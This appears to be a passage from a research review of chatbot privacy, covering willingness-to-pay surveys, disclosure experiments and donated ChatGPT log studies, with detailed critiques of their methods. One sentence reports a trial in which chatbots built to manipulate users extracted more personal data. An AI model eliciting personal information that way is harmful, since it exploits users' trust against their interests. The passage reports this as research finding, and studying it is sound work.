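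The privacy calculus also requires a figure for the benefit of using AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

Each answer shows only whether a person's price is above or below one amount, but together the answers form a curve of how many people keep their access at each price. The median, the offer that half of users would accept, was about $11. The mean, the area under the curve up to $500, was $124.50.

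The two figures are far apart because some people value chatbots very highly. About 12% refused even $500. Counted at exactly $500 each, they account for $60 of the mean, nearly half. Frequency of use was the best predictor of a high price, and the median for regular users was almost $37 higher than for infrequent users.

Half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for roughly the price of a lunch, so the benefit to a typical user is modest. If losing privacy bothered these people a lot, many of them should already have stopped. The 12% would have reason to leave only if they valued the privacy they lose at more than $500 a month, so their continued use is almost no evidence of how much they care about it.

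The benefit is also growing. In July 2025 the mean benefit was $98, but the median was only $2 to $3 (the paper gives both $2.27 and $3.40). If chatbots become more useful while privacy worries stay the same, the privacy calculus predicts that people will use them more and disclose more to them. Someone comparing concern with use over those months could mistake this for a widening privacy paradox.

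These answers are hypothetical too, and people may ask for more in a survey than they would accept in cash. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect any such bias to be similar in both years, which would make the increase more reliable than either year's figure.

### Why the two sets of values cannot be subtracted

Both studies give dollars per month, but subtracting the cost of lost privacy from the benefit of access doesn't produce a very meaningful result. Avoiding human review, sponsored answers and training is worth $20.63 a month in total, if the three values simply add up. Subtracting this from the median value of access gives −$9, which suggests that the typical user would be better off without chatbots. Subtracting it from the mean gives +$104, which suggests that users gain a great deal.

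One problem is that the two surveys sampled different people. Zou's participants came from Prolific in June 2026, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had surveyed a separate online sample three months earlier. Zou's model also gives everyone the same underlying value for each feature, apart from the splits by sensitivity and concern, while the value of access ranges from almost nothing to more than $500. People who care most about human review may be light users with little to lose by leaving, or heavy users who have told their assistant a great deal. The result would differ greatly between these cases, and the same people would have to answer both questions to show which is right.

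The questions also measure different kinds of value. Zou estimated what people would pay to avoid a loss of privacy, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked what people would accept to give up something they already had. People usually demand several times as much to give something up as they would pay for it, as in the experiment that Cofone cites.

As a rough illustration, dividing the median value of access by three, the typical ratio for ordinary goods, gives a willingness to pay of under $4. Multiplying the value of avoiding human review by five, roughly the ratio for privacy, suggests people might demand $56 to accept it. Either conversion changes the balance by more than most real differences between users would.

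Researchers can ask what users would pay for privacy, which assumes it isn't yet theirs, or what they would accept for losing it, which assumes it is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could choose between these questions when they studied access, because their respondents already had it. The right question for chatbot privacy is unclear because the norms that determine whether users already have a claim to keep reviewers out are still unsettled.

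The most serious problem is double counting. The amount of money someone would accept to go a month without AI already reflects everything about using it, including any unease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answers are worth $30 a month to the woman with the lump, and that her unease at the thought of a reviewer reading them reduces that value by $8. She would give up the chatbot for $22. Subtracting the $8 again would leave $14, which is too low.

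This applies only to drawbacks she knows about. If she has never heard of human review, she will ask for the full $30, and a researcher would be right to subtract $8 to estimate how she would choose if she knew about it. In Malki's survey, only 40% of users had heard of company staff reading chats. The value of access therefore probably accounts for the drawback of human review for some users but not others, so no single correction would work for everyone.

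A month without the chatbot also spares her only the risk from new conversations, because the company may keep her old ones. If she is uneasy mostly about what she typed last year, that unease will hardly affect the price she names.

A single survey could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could tell one randomly chosen group of users that people may review their chats and tell the rest that nobody will, then ask everyone how much they would need to be paid to give up the chatbot for a month. Because both groups would be asked about the same kind of payment, the difference between their answers would show how much human review lowers the value of access. Zou's experiment already allows a similar comparison, because participants could reject both plans. An analysis that kept those refusals would show how often human review makes people prefer no assistant at all.

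## Experiments that record what people choose and disclose

Zou's respondents chose between imaginary plans, and most questionnaires ask people what they would disclose. An experiment can record what people do when their choices have real consequences. Researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of the same situation, so the groups should have similar worries, knowledge and habits on average. If one group discloses much more, the version it faced is the likely cause.

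### Small incentives and small frictions

Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, describe an experiment they first wrote up in 2017, several years before ChatGPT. It was part of a rollout of digital wallets (software for holding digital currency) to thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students saw the available wallets in a random order. The order affected which wallet they adopted, and their choices often clashed with their stated privacy preferences.

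Under the privacy calculus, the order of a list shouldn't affect which wallet people choose, because being listed first doesn't make a wallet safer or more useful. Bounded rationality explains why it might, since people who can't easily compare the options may take the first one listed.

Small incentives also sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. This is less of a problem for the privacy calculus, since the students got the reward while their friends lost privacy. But the result is a poor measure of how much students value their own privacy.

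Reassuring but irrelevant information made students more willing to give up data, and more information about the privacy trade-offs didn't stop them from going against their stated preferences. Athey and colleagues conclude that "notice and choice", the policy of telling people about data practices and letting them decide, is unlikely to protect them.

*Designing Consent* reports a newer field experiment with the banners that ask web users to accept cookies. When the design didn't push them either way, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. Putting some options behind extra clicks strongly shifted users towards the options that were easier to reach. Many users dismissed the banner without choosing, so the default setting applied.

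If a click or two can change the outcome, the outcome says little about how much someone values privacy.

### Known and unknown odds of a leak

Opaque processing leaves people unsure how likely harm is, and a survey can't easily show how that uncertainty affects their choices. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, by Alexander Erlei and colleagues, reports an experiment that tested this effect. The 610 participants, recruited online, visited a simulated shop and earned coins worth 2 cents each. They could choose a standard basket of products, which paid 20 coins, or one personalised by an AI system, which paid 35. To get the personalised basket, they had to submit three facts about themselves and risk paying 30 coins more for a later purchase.

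About half the participants knew that the chance of the extra charge was 30%. The rest knew only that it was somewhere between 10% and 50%. Erlei and colleagues also varied the reason for the charge:

- Demographic data: a leak would reveal the participant's gender, age and income range to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then raise the price.
- Preference data: a leak would reveal how the participant had answered questions about patience, risk and sharing money, with the same effect on the price.
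- Neutral: participants submitted the same demographic data, but a lottery decided who paid the charge, and no leak was involved.

The money at stake was the same in every version, so the neutral groups show how people respond to the gamble alone. Any further drop in the leak groups should come from the threat of the leak.

The expected payoffs are simple to work out:

| Assumed chance of the charge | Personalised basket | Standard basket |
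|---|---|---|
| 10% (best case) | 35 − 3 = 32 | 20 |
| 30% (known odds, or midpoint) | 35 − 9 = 26 | 20 |
| 50% (worst case) | 35 − 15 = 20 | 20 |

In the decision rule, B is 15 coins and L is 30. At known odds of 30%, personalisation is worth 6 coins more on average, so someone who cares only about the average payoff should choose it. The discomfort of exposure, c, has to be worth at least 6 coins before she has a reason to refuse. If she assumes the worst case, she breaks even, so any discomfort is reason enough.

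These are the shares of people who chose personalisation:

| Odds of the charge | Neutral | Preference data could leak | Demographic data could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: 30% | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Unknown: 10% to 50% | 56% | 42% | 34% |

When participants knew the odds, the threat of a leak made no measurable difference. About half refused even in the neutral group, so most refusals probably reflect a dislike of gambling rather than a wish to protect data.

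When the odds were unknown, both leak groups chose personalisation less often than the neutral group. The difference was clear for demographic data (p = 0.002) but only just significant for preference data (p = 0.048). The difference between these two effects could easily be due to chance.

#### Whether the odds made the difference

Erlei and colleagues conclude that ambiguity drives people away from personalised AI when their data might leak. For this to be true, the threat of a leak must matter more when the odds are unknown than when they are known, but they don't test this interaction directly. They test the known and unknown odds separately and find significant differences only when the odds are unknown. That pattern can occur even when the two effects differ little from each other.

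A rough check using the published shares assumes that each group had 100 people and that exactly half of every known-odds group chose personalisation. The leak groups with unknown odds averaged 38%, which is 18 points below the neutral group, compared with an assumed drop of zero for known odds. The margin of error on that 18-point difference is about 17 points, so the interaction only just passes the usual significance test. It would fail if the known-odds leak groups had been even 3 points below their neutral group. The result is plausible but needs a larger replication.

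It's also unclear why unknown odds would have this effect. A general dislike of ambiguity can't explain it, because people in the neutral version were no less willing to choose personalisation when the odds were unknown. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people facing unknown odds assumed something close to the worst case. They would then expect to gain almost nothing from personalisation, so even a small feeling of betrayal would be enough to make them reject it.

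Participants did expect to feel more betrayed by a leak than by losing the lottery, by about one point on a five-point scale, whether or not they knew the odds. But if unknown odds made everyone pessimistic, the gain should have shrunk in the neutral group too, and fewer people there should have chosen personalisation. The explanation works only if the word "leak" itself made people more pessimistic. The researchers asked participants in the unknown-odds groups to estimate the odds. Comparing those estimates between the leak and neutral groups would be a good test, but the published analysis doesn't do this.

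#### What the bids for a privacy label measure

Participants could also bid for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. Someone with the label could safely take the 35-coin basket instead of the standard 20-coin one, so the label was worth at most 15 coins. Strong feelings about privacy didn't raise this limit, because anyone could avoid a leak without the label by taking the standard basket.

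Users of the AI bid 17.7 coins on average and non-users bid 13.6. Non-users, who had refused personalisation, should have bid the full 15 coins, and users should have bid less because they had shown that they would tolerate the risk. For someone with no discomfort beyond a 30% chance of losing 30 coins, the right bid would be the expected loss of 9 coins.

Erlei and colleagues see this as a sign of strong demand for transparency about privacy. But participants in the neutral group, who were bidding to skip a lottery, offered about as much as those bidding to avoid a leak, so people may have been paying for certainty of any kind.

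Overbidding also cost very little. The computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the random price, not their own bid. Bidding 17.7 instead of 15 therefore mattered only if the price fell between the two, which would happen 9% of the time, with an average loss of 1.35 coins when it did. The expected loss was about 0.12 coins, or a quarter of a cent, so participants had little reason to think hard about their bids. One in five people who bought the label then chose the standard basket, which didn't expose them to the risk they had paid to remove.

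The changes in the bids are better evidence about privacy. After learning that their data had leaked, participants raised their bids by 3.65 coins for preference data and 2.86 for demographic data, while those who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs. A leak therefore seems to bother people in a way that losing the same amount by chance does not.

In the second round, the odds of choosing personalisation were about six times as high for people whose data had leaked as for everyone else. The paper suggests that they may have become used to leaks or resigned to them. But only people who had chosen personalisation in the first round could suffer a leak, while the comparison group included everyone who had refused it, so the two groups probably differed before any leak happened. A fair test would compare first-round users who suffered a leak with first-round users who didn't.

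#### Earlier evidence that uncertainty makes people less careful

Some earlier studies point the other way. According to Erlei and colleagues, Acquisti and Grossklags found in 2005 that people valued their information less when they were unsure who would receive it and for what purpose. In 2022, Nikolai Sachs and Daniel Schnurr found that people preferred not to know how likely a privacy violation was when the violation would mean a loss.

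Cofone gives a reason to expect this. People may play down a future harm that seems vague, reasoning that if nothing bad has happened yet, perhaps nothing will. Under this explanation, uncertainty leads people to disclose more, but in the shop experiment it led them to disclose less.

Both results may be right, because they involve different kinds of uncertainty. Participants in the shop knew exactly what a leak would cost them and that the chance of one was at least 10%, so they couldn't reasonably treat it as zero. A chatbot user isn't given a minimum probability, and if she can't picture who might misuse her chats or how, she may ignore the possible harm altogether.

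Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a range of 0% to 60%. The midpoint would still be 30%, but an optimist could now assume there was no risk. If more people chose personalisation, the original minimum had probably been keeping them away. Researchers could then also leave the harm vague, which would bring the experiment closer to the uncertainty chatbot users face.

### When people know that someone will profit

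People may care about what the recipient does with their data as well as the odds of harm. Wu tested this with 1,188 people, mostly students, in *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*. Participants answered 50 questions about their habits and attitudes, which produced a profile of five personality scores attached to their name and email address. They then decided whether to release this profile to other people for money.

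Each participant made the decision under four conditions, in random order. Each time, they said which of five prices, from 1 cent to $2.99, they would accept. Wu then picked one condition at random and carried out the participant's decision, so the disclosure was real.

| What the participant knew | Refused every price |
|---|---|
| One person would receive the profile | 21% |
| 30 people would receive it | 29% |
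| One person would receive it and could profit from it | 37% |
| One person would receive it and could sell it to a third party | About 40% |

More people were unwilling to share their profile when it might be resold than when 30 strangers would see it. Those still willing to share wanted about 39 cents more than when one person would receive the profile and resale wasn't mentioned. The pattern held when the third party was another participant, so it wasn't just due to people imagining a sinister buyer.

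The privacy calculus can explain why people mind 30 readers more than one, since more readers mean more ways for something to go wrong. It explains less well why they mind a single reader who makes money from their data. Contextual integrity fits that case better, because the terms on which the data is shared have changed even if the audience has barely grown. Wu also suggests that people may feel they still own their data and want a share of the profit.

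The experiment raised privacy salience, meaning how much a person is thinking about privacy when choosing, without showing participants the words "privacy" or "security" until the final questions. This mattered because, as Wu notes, an earlier study by Idris Adjerid and colleagues found that people chose more protective options when researchers called them "privacy settings" instead of "survey settings".

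But participants who see four versions of the same offer can easily spot what has changed, and may react more strongly to it. Their first decisions, made before they had anything to compare, are closer to everyday life. In those decisions, the effect of mentioning resale was about half as large on the statistical scale. An estimated 34% or so refused when they knew about resale, compared with roughly 25% when they didn't. The difference between the resale and 30-reader versions disappeared.

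Information changed behaviour in this experiment but not among the MIT students, and its content may explain the difference. Wu told people one fact about who would profit, just before they chose, and they could act on it by saying no. A chatbot's privacy policy is longer, and refusing its terms usually means giving up the chatbot.

### What people tell chatbots in experiments

A person can release a finished profile with a single decision but makes dozens of small ones while talking to a chatbot. In *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) varied how human a chatbot seemed in an online experiment and observed what 222 people disclosed. Human-like features can make a chatbot feel socially closer but may also make it unsettling.

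People with more privacy concerns disclosed less, as the privacy calculus predicts. The link was weaker for highly sensitive information, which seems surprising because a worried person has the most to lose by disclosing it. One possible reason is that nearly everyone holds back sensitive facts, so concern makes less difference. Another is that people may mention a sensitive fact because they need to, as the woman with the lump does.

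Trust did not reliably lead people to disclose more, perhaps because someone can trust a chatbot and still have nothing to tell it. In Qiu and colleagues' survey, trust was the strongest predictor of *willingness* to disclose, so Zhang and Zhu may be right that actually sharing information works differently from intending to share it. Norberg and colleagues' 2007 study of students had a similar result.

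The findings about concern and trust are weaker evidence of cause and effect, however, because Zhang and Zhu randomly assigned the chatbot's design, not participants' levels of concern or trust. People who worry about privacy may also be more reserved in general, and would disclose less for that reason alone.

In a randomised trial with 502 people, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues found that chatbots designed to get people to reveal personal data obtained significantly more of it than ordinary chatbots did (*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, 2025).

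#### Help with removing identifying details

People often skip privacy protections that take little effort, and experiments can test what happens when those protections are made easier to use. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a topic where honest answers can be embarrassing. One group could not change its answers afterwards, while a second could edit the transcript freely. A third could also edit it, with help from an AI system that highlighted identifying details and suggested replacements, such as "young adult" for "18 years old".

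The suggestions significantly reduced the amount of identifying information, and the answers remained about as relevant and clear. Free editing was less reliable because some people used it to elaborate and disclosed something new.

This is useful evidence about why people skip protection, because participants gave up almost none of the benefit, B, by replacing a name with a placeholder after the interview was over. Participants who were indifferent to privacy or convinced that protection was pointless would have had little reason to accept the suggestions. Many people apparently don't notice which details identify them, or don't want the work of finding them. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, since the highlights both pointed out the details and saved effort. Some participants may also have accepted the suggestions simply because the software offered them.

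The group that received suggestions protected its privacy better, but all three groups felt about equally in control of their privacy. A survey that measured only feelings of control would not have detected the effect.

The chatbot had already processed the original answers by the time they were edited. Li and colleagues also collected the unedited transcripts, which they needed to measure the changes. A similar tool in a consumer chatbot would protect people from the provider only if it ran on their own device before the message was sent.

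#### Chatbots that promise to forget

A temporary chat removes some of the risk in advance. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, studied how people are affected when a chatbot tells them it won't remember them. Participants talked to a chatbot in two sessions over two days, one about loneliness and lost relationships and the other about harmless topics such as music and cooking. The chatbot introduced itself to one group as a friendly stranger that would not remember them, and to the other as a companion that would.

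People felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger when the loneliness questions came first. When the harmless questions came first, the difference in comfort disappeared, and people enjoyed talking to the companion more. Memory may therefore seem intrusive at first but welcome after an easy conversation with the chatbot. This would help explain why someone might object to memory in a survey but leave it on after a month of use.

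The study is weaker evidence about disclosure, because Cox and colleagues measured how people felt and did not read what they wrote. The two chatbots also differed in how they presented themselves as well as in memory, one as a stranger free of judgement and the other as a companion. Participants may have liked the stranger because it wouldn't judge them, without thinking about who stored the conversation.

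The researchers logged the text from both groups, including people who had been told that the chatbot would not retain the conversation. Those participants could not see that their text was being stored, so the promise made them more comfortable without reducing the number of records. Consumer chatbots have a milder version of this problem. A user who thinks a "temporary" chat is deleted when she closes the window will underestimate how long the provider may keep it.

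### What short, paid tasks leave out

Because these experiments assigned people to conditions at random, they show fairly well that the same kinds of people make different choices when a menu changes order, a buyer appears or software highlights a name. Their behaviour in any one of these situations is therefore a poor measure of a fixed value that they place on privacy. The experiments can't show how much a person's lasting concern about privacy affects what she discloses, because none of them made some people more concerned about privacy in general and left others as they were.

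The tasks also remove some of the most likely causes of the privacy paradox. Present bias had little chance to affect choices in the shop experiment, because the extra charge would come within the same session. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that real leaks usually take longer to do damage, so people can discount the harm. Resignation was also largely absent from the resale experiment, because participants had good reason to believe that nobody could get their personality scores without their consent. Wu points out that people who know about data brokers may feel differently.

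Opaque processing is even harder to reproduce. Participants in the shop had to correctly answer four questions about the rules, including how a leak could happen and what it would cost. Few chatbot users could pass an equivalent test about their provider. An experiment could leave the terms as vague as they are in real life, but researchers would then find it hard to tell what participants thought they were agreeing to.

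The stakes were also small. Choosing the standard basket at known odds meant giving up an average of 12 cents, and the highest price for a personality profile was $2.99. As in Zou's survey, the people most reluctant to give strangers information for money were probably missing from the sample.

Above all, most participants had no pressing need for what the system offered. Researchers can pay people to describe their loneliness or a job interview, but they can't recreate the urgency of having just found a lump. Participants therefore had much less to gain from disclosing than people do in the conversations that matter most. A warning might cut disclosure by a fifth among people answering questions for a few dollars, but have almost no effect on someone who is frightened and wants an answer that night.

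## Chat logs: what people tell chatbots

Unlike most experiments, chat logs record people working on their own problems. Researchers now get most of these logs through data donation. A user requests a copy of her data from the chatbot company and sends the researchers the file containing her chat history, usually in return for a small payment. The researchers remove names and contact details as far as they can, then use a language model to label the messages because there are too many for people to read.

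The donors wrote their messages before they knew a researcher would see them, unlike the people in earlier studies. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), for example, used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Software detected names or other identifying details in over 70% of the queries, and almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic such as drug use or sexual preferences.

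The 70% figure does not reliably show how often people identify themselves. Many WildChat users asked for stories, and the software could not distinguish fictional characters from real people. It also counted the names of organisations. Some people may have chosen WildChat to keep sexual or forbidden requests away from their own OpenAI accounts, which would inflate the 15% figure. But some of the disclosures were plainly real, including a passport number, and they came from people who had agreed to share their chats. Users didn't need an account, so they may have felt anonymous.

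### Health in 179,057 conversations

In February 2026, 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their ChatGPT histories through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 of them, leaving out people who had written very little.

The researchers gave the users' messages to Llama 3.3, an open model that they could run without sending the chats to another company. The model assigned each conversation a category of health information and a risk score from 1 to 5.

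| Risk score | What earns it | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | No personal health information | 79% |
| 2 (low) | Diet, exercise or sleep, or details such as age and job given as context | 14% |
| 3 (moderate) | Symptoms, or health hazards where the person lives | 3.3% |
| 4 or 5 (high or extreme) | A named clinic or doctor (4), or a patient number or stigmatised condition (5) | 3.6% |

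About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information, but two-thirds of those scored only 2. A conversation in which someone gives her age while asking for a workout plan would get this score. About 7% of all conversations included symptoms or something more sensitive.

The woman with the lump would probably score 3, or 4 if she named her clinic. A question about depression would score 5 even if nothing in it could identify the person who asked. The score therefore reflects the topic more than the chance of harm, so the 3.62% of conversations with high or extreme scores can't be used as p in the decision rule.

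Zaman and Hoque told the model to assume that any symptom, drug or lab result belonged to the user unless the user said otherwise. The model must therefore have treated some students' coursework questions as details of their own health. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which analysed all 1,252 histories, found that coursework was about as common as work. The model could also miss disclosures, because it did not work on Nigerian languages such as Hausa and because software had already replaced many names and places with generic labels, which may have hidden some clinics.

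Two of the researchers reviewed 200 of the labelled cases and judged the model right in 94% of them. They judged its answers by their own rules, under which a nursing student's homework could count as a correctly labelled disclosure. The check therefore shows that the model followed its instructions fairly well, but not whether the symptoms it found were the users' own.

### What ChatGPT saved to memory

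The donated files also listed what ChatGPT had saved to memory. Zaman and Hoque searched the message just before each of 7,051 entries for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. They found such a phrase before 4.64% of the entries and classed the other 95.36% as automatic.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) got almost the same result (96%) from 2,050 entries from a separate group of 80 donors, mostly from Europe and the United States. But they used a similar keyword search, so the two studies could share errors. For example, "From now on, call me Anna" is a request to remember something but contains none of the usual keywords. Zaman and Hoque would also have missed a request made two messages earlier. Still, even if the search missed as many requests as it found, about 91% of entries would be automatic.

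Zaman and Hoque go further and describe the entries as saved without consent, in conflict with OpenAI's assurances that users control memory. This claim is less convincing because an OpenAI help page, quoted by Dash and colleagues, said ChatGPT might save useful details "without you needing to ask". A user who read that page and left memory on arguably accepted this, although many users won't have read it.

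OpenAI also said in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues found health information in the ChatGPT memories of 35% of their donors. This finding conflicts more directly with what OpenAI had told users, but a model labelled the entries, and its labels matched those of human reviewers only 74% of the time.

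Zaman and Hoque report an even higher rate of health information, 41% of all entries, but this is inconsistent with their own scores. They gave 82% of entries a score of 1, which by their rules means no personal health information, so the share based on the scores is 18%. At least 1,608 of the 2,899 entries labelled as health information must therefore have a score of 1.

They also argue that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk facts, but overall, 3.63% of the memory entries had high or extreme scores, almost the same as the 3.62% of conversations.

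Memory does change how long a disclosure lasts. Zaman and Hoque give the example of a passing question about a cough that becomes a saved note about a persistent cough. The woman's doctor might tell her on Monday that the lump is harmless, while ChatGPT's memory still records that she has one. To correct the entry, she would have to find it, which is harder now that OpenAI shows a summary by default instead of the list of entries, a change it had made by September 2026. Zaman and Hoque believe that the exported files no longer include the entries either, so researchers may be unable to repeat the test on newer accounts.

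### What the remaining messages give away

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) also covers 1,057 ChatGPT users, almost certainly the same people. Both papers list 456 users in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan, all recruited through Clickworker, with data collected in February 2026. Any agreement between the two papers is therefore not independent confirmation.

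Zaman and Garimella report that 34.5% of the 1.24 million donated messages contained personal information. A quarter of these messages were about work or education, while only 5.3% fell into the two categories for physical and mental health. Even if each of those health messages came from a different conversation, only about 11% of the donated conversations would include one, roughly half the share that Zaman and Hoque found. Zaman and Hoque's share is probably higher mainly because they also counted diet, exercise and personal details given as context.

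The 34.5% is also hard to interpret because the model seems to have flagged much more than it was supposed to. Its published instructions were to flag people who stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or background, but only about 11% of the flagged messages ended up in the matching categories. Many of the rest were about jobs, habits or moods.

Overflagging did no harm in the next step. Zaman and Garimella removed the flagged messages and used the same model to predict each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the model wrongly puts people in a group or misses people who belong there.

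| Attribute | Model's F1 | F1 from always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model got a person's country or gender right, it typically needed only the first 5% of their messages. The result for country is less surprising, since someone who writes in Portuguese is quite likely to be Brazilian. The model also relied on stereotypes. It identified only half of the women, often because it assumed that people asking technical questions were men, and it didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over.

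A user who withholds a fact may therefore leave a wrong guess uncorrected. For example, a woman who writes software might see advertisements meant for men. The study tested what someone holding the logs could infer, not what OpenAI does infer. It also did not test whether a model could guess an illness the user never mentioned.

Zaman and Garimella also compared the ChatGPT histories of 212 of the Indian donors with their Google and YouTube histories. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while ChatGPT revealed more about age, education and voting preference. A resigned user is right that Google could already work out a lot about her, but her chats may still add something.

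### Whether people are disclosing more

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 different people, who requested their chat histories under the right of access in European data protection law. Half of them lived in the United States. The 80 donors in the memory study by Dash and colleagues came from this group.

GPT-4o detected personal data in 35% of the conversations and 22% of the turns (a turn is one message and its reply). The rate depended heavily on the task, and more than half of the conversations about health, mental health, job searches and drafting emails contained personal data. This is roughly what the privacy calculus predicts, because a chatbot can't write a useful job application for someone who won't describe her work.

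The labels were only 79% accurate when checked against human judgements. Some of the errors may have been about the type of data rather than whether any was present. Still, a 21% error rate is large when the model flagged only 22% of the turns.

Karnam and colleagues also found that the share of donors who disclosed something personal in a given month rose from 60–70% in the early months to over 90% later. They suggest that people may have come to trust ChatGPT more. But the share would also rise if people used ChatGPT more often, even if they were no more likely to disclose something in any one conversation. If every conversation has a 35% chance of containing personal data, someone with two conversations a month has a 58% chance of disclosing something at least once (1 − 0.65²), and someone with six has a 92% chance.

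The share of conversations that contain a disclosure is a better measure, because it doesn't automatically rise with use. *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that conversations combining a personal disclosure with a concrete request grew to a fifth or more of use over three years. Disclosure therefore seems to have become more common, at least among the donors in those four countries. This could mean that they worried less, or that better answers gave them more reason to disclose.

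### Opt-outs and reactions to incidents

Logs could in principle settle arguments about what people do to protect their privacy, because they don't depend on what people remember doing. But none of these studies reports how many donors had opted out of training. The help pages from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic discussed earlier explain how to opt out but don't include figures on how many people do.

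In Zaman and Hoque's study, 291 of the 1,057 users had no memory entries, which is the closest thing to a record of users protecting their privacy. The researchers suggest that some of these users had switched memory off, which would be a protective action. If all of them had, 28% of users would have taken this step, but some may never have written anything that ChatGPT saved.

Donated histories also leave out some of the best evidence that people protect their privacy, because temporary chats don't enter a user's history and deleted chats disappear from it. If the woman with the lump had used a temporary chat, her file would contain neither the medical question nor any sign that she had protected it. Researchers might conclude that she never discussed her health with the chatbot.

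Privacy incidents may also show whether concern changes what people tell chatbots. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* describes how researchers discovered in August 2025 that Google was making some ChatGPT conversations searchable after users had inadvertently shared them. The conversations exposed passport numbers and medical records. If the news made people more careful, they should have disclosed less in the following weeks.

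Karnam and colleagues analysed histories up to October 2025, so their data cover the incident, but they looked for changes after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, not after August 2025. None of the other log studies compares use before and after a privacy incident or policy change. The Clickworker histories end in February 2026, the month OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, so they would capture little of any reaction.

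A comparison of disclosure rates before and after the incident could find no change even if users cared about it. People who quit ChatGPT over the incident would be unlikely to join a later study of regular users, and those who stayed could sensibly stop creating public links without telling ChatGPT any less.

### Who donates their chats

Donating a chat history is itself a privacy decision. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for the conversations, so their data exclude anyone who wanted more. They also required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which ruled out people who tried ChatGPT, became uneasy and left. Zaman and Hoque's donors needed enough technical skill to export a file.

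Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. They offered the users another $20 to donate their chats, and only 237 (21%) did. Because everyone had answered the same survey, the researchers could make a rare comparison between donors and non-donors.

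People who were more willing to confide in chatbots were also more willing to donate their chat logs. A one-point increase in the self-disclosure score was associated with about 46% higher odds of donating, with other characteristics held constant. For someone with an average chance of donating, that is an increase from 21% to 28%. If donors to other studies are similar, donated logs overstate how much the average user discloses.

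Donors were also more often single, had lower well-being and had used the service for longer. The supplement is inconsistent about how intensively they used it. Its text describes donors as heavier users, but the table and its caption show that heavier users were less likely to donate.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for these differences with a Heckman model, which estimates who is likely to donate and adjusts the later results. But their equation for predicting donation included only age, gender, relationship status and time on the service. It left out self-disclosure, the difference that matters most for estimating how much people tell chatbots.

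The comparison did not test privacy concern, so it doesn't show whether donors care less about privacy. It is reasonable to guess that they do, since worried people have an obvious reason to refuse, but someone who distrusts technology companies could still be happy to help a university. Donors could also choose which chats to share and redact sensitive passages, so the files may understate what they had disclosed. Recruiting people who confide more creates a bias in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

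### What a log leaves out

Even a complete set of logs from a random sample would be weak evidence for a privacy paradox, because it wouldn't show how worried each person was about privacy. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive, but the donated chats came from other people.

A log also doesn't show what its author held back. The woman might describe the lump but leave out an earlier abortion because she fears the record could reach the police. Researchers would count one medical disclosure and miss that she had withheld the fact that worried her most. To find such cases, they would have to ask donors what concerns them, what they know about data practices and what they have avoided telling a chatbot.

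*Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports a small study of 41 people, mostly students and staff at a university. A chatbot asked each person set questions about a pet, a graduation ceremony or a morning routine. Participants could refuse to answer any question, so the researchers could see when they withheld information. A questionnaire then tested what they knew about privacy risks.

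About three-quarters of participants lacked a basic understanding of those risks, but even some of the better-informed ones told the chatbot more than it had asked for. Ive and colleagues had promised to anonymise the answers and keep them away from outside AI companies, so participants who believed them had little reason to withhold details such as a pet's name, however much they knew about privacy. The extra disclosures are therefore weak evidence that knowledge doesn't make people careful.

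## Interviews: how users explain their own choices

Interviewers can ask people why they shared personal details with a chatbot and whether those details were true, which a chat log may not show. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people in July and August 2023, all but one of them ChatGPT users. Participants brought at least three of their own conversations and explained what they had wanted from the chatbot and whether sharing personal details had worried them. One woman who asked for diet advice had given the chatbot a false weight.

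ChatGPT's settings have changed since then, so participants' comments about particular controls are out of date. The reasons they gave for their choices are still useful and, together with later studies, suggest four kinds of explanation: deliberate trade-offs, ignorance, resignation and habit.

### Deliberate trade-offs

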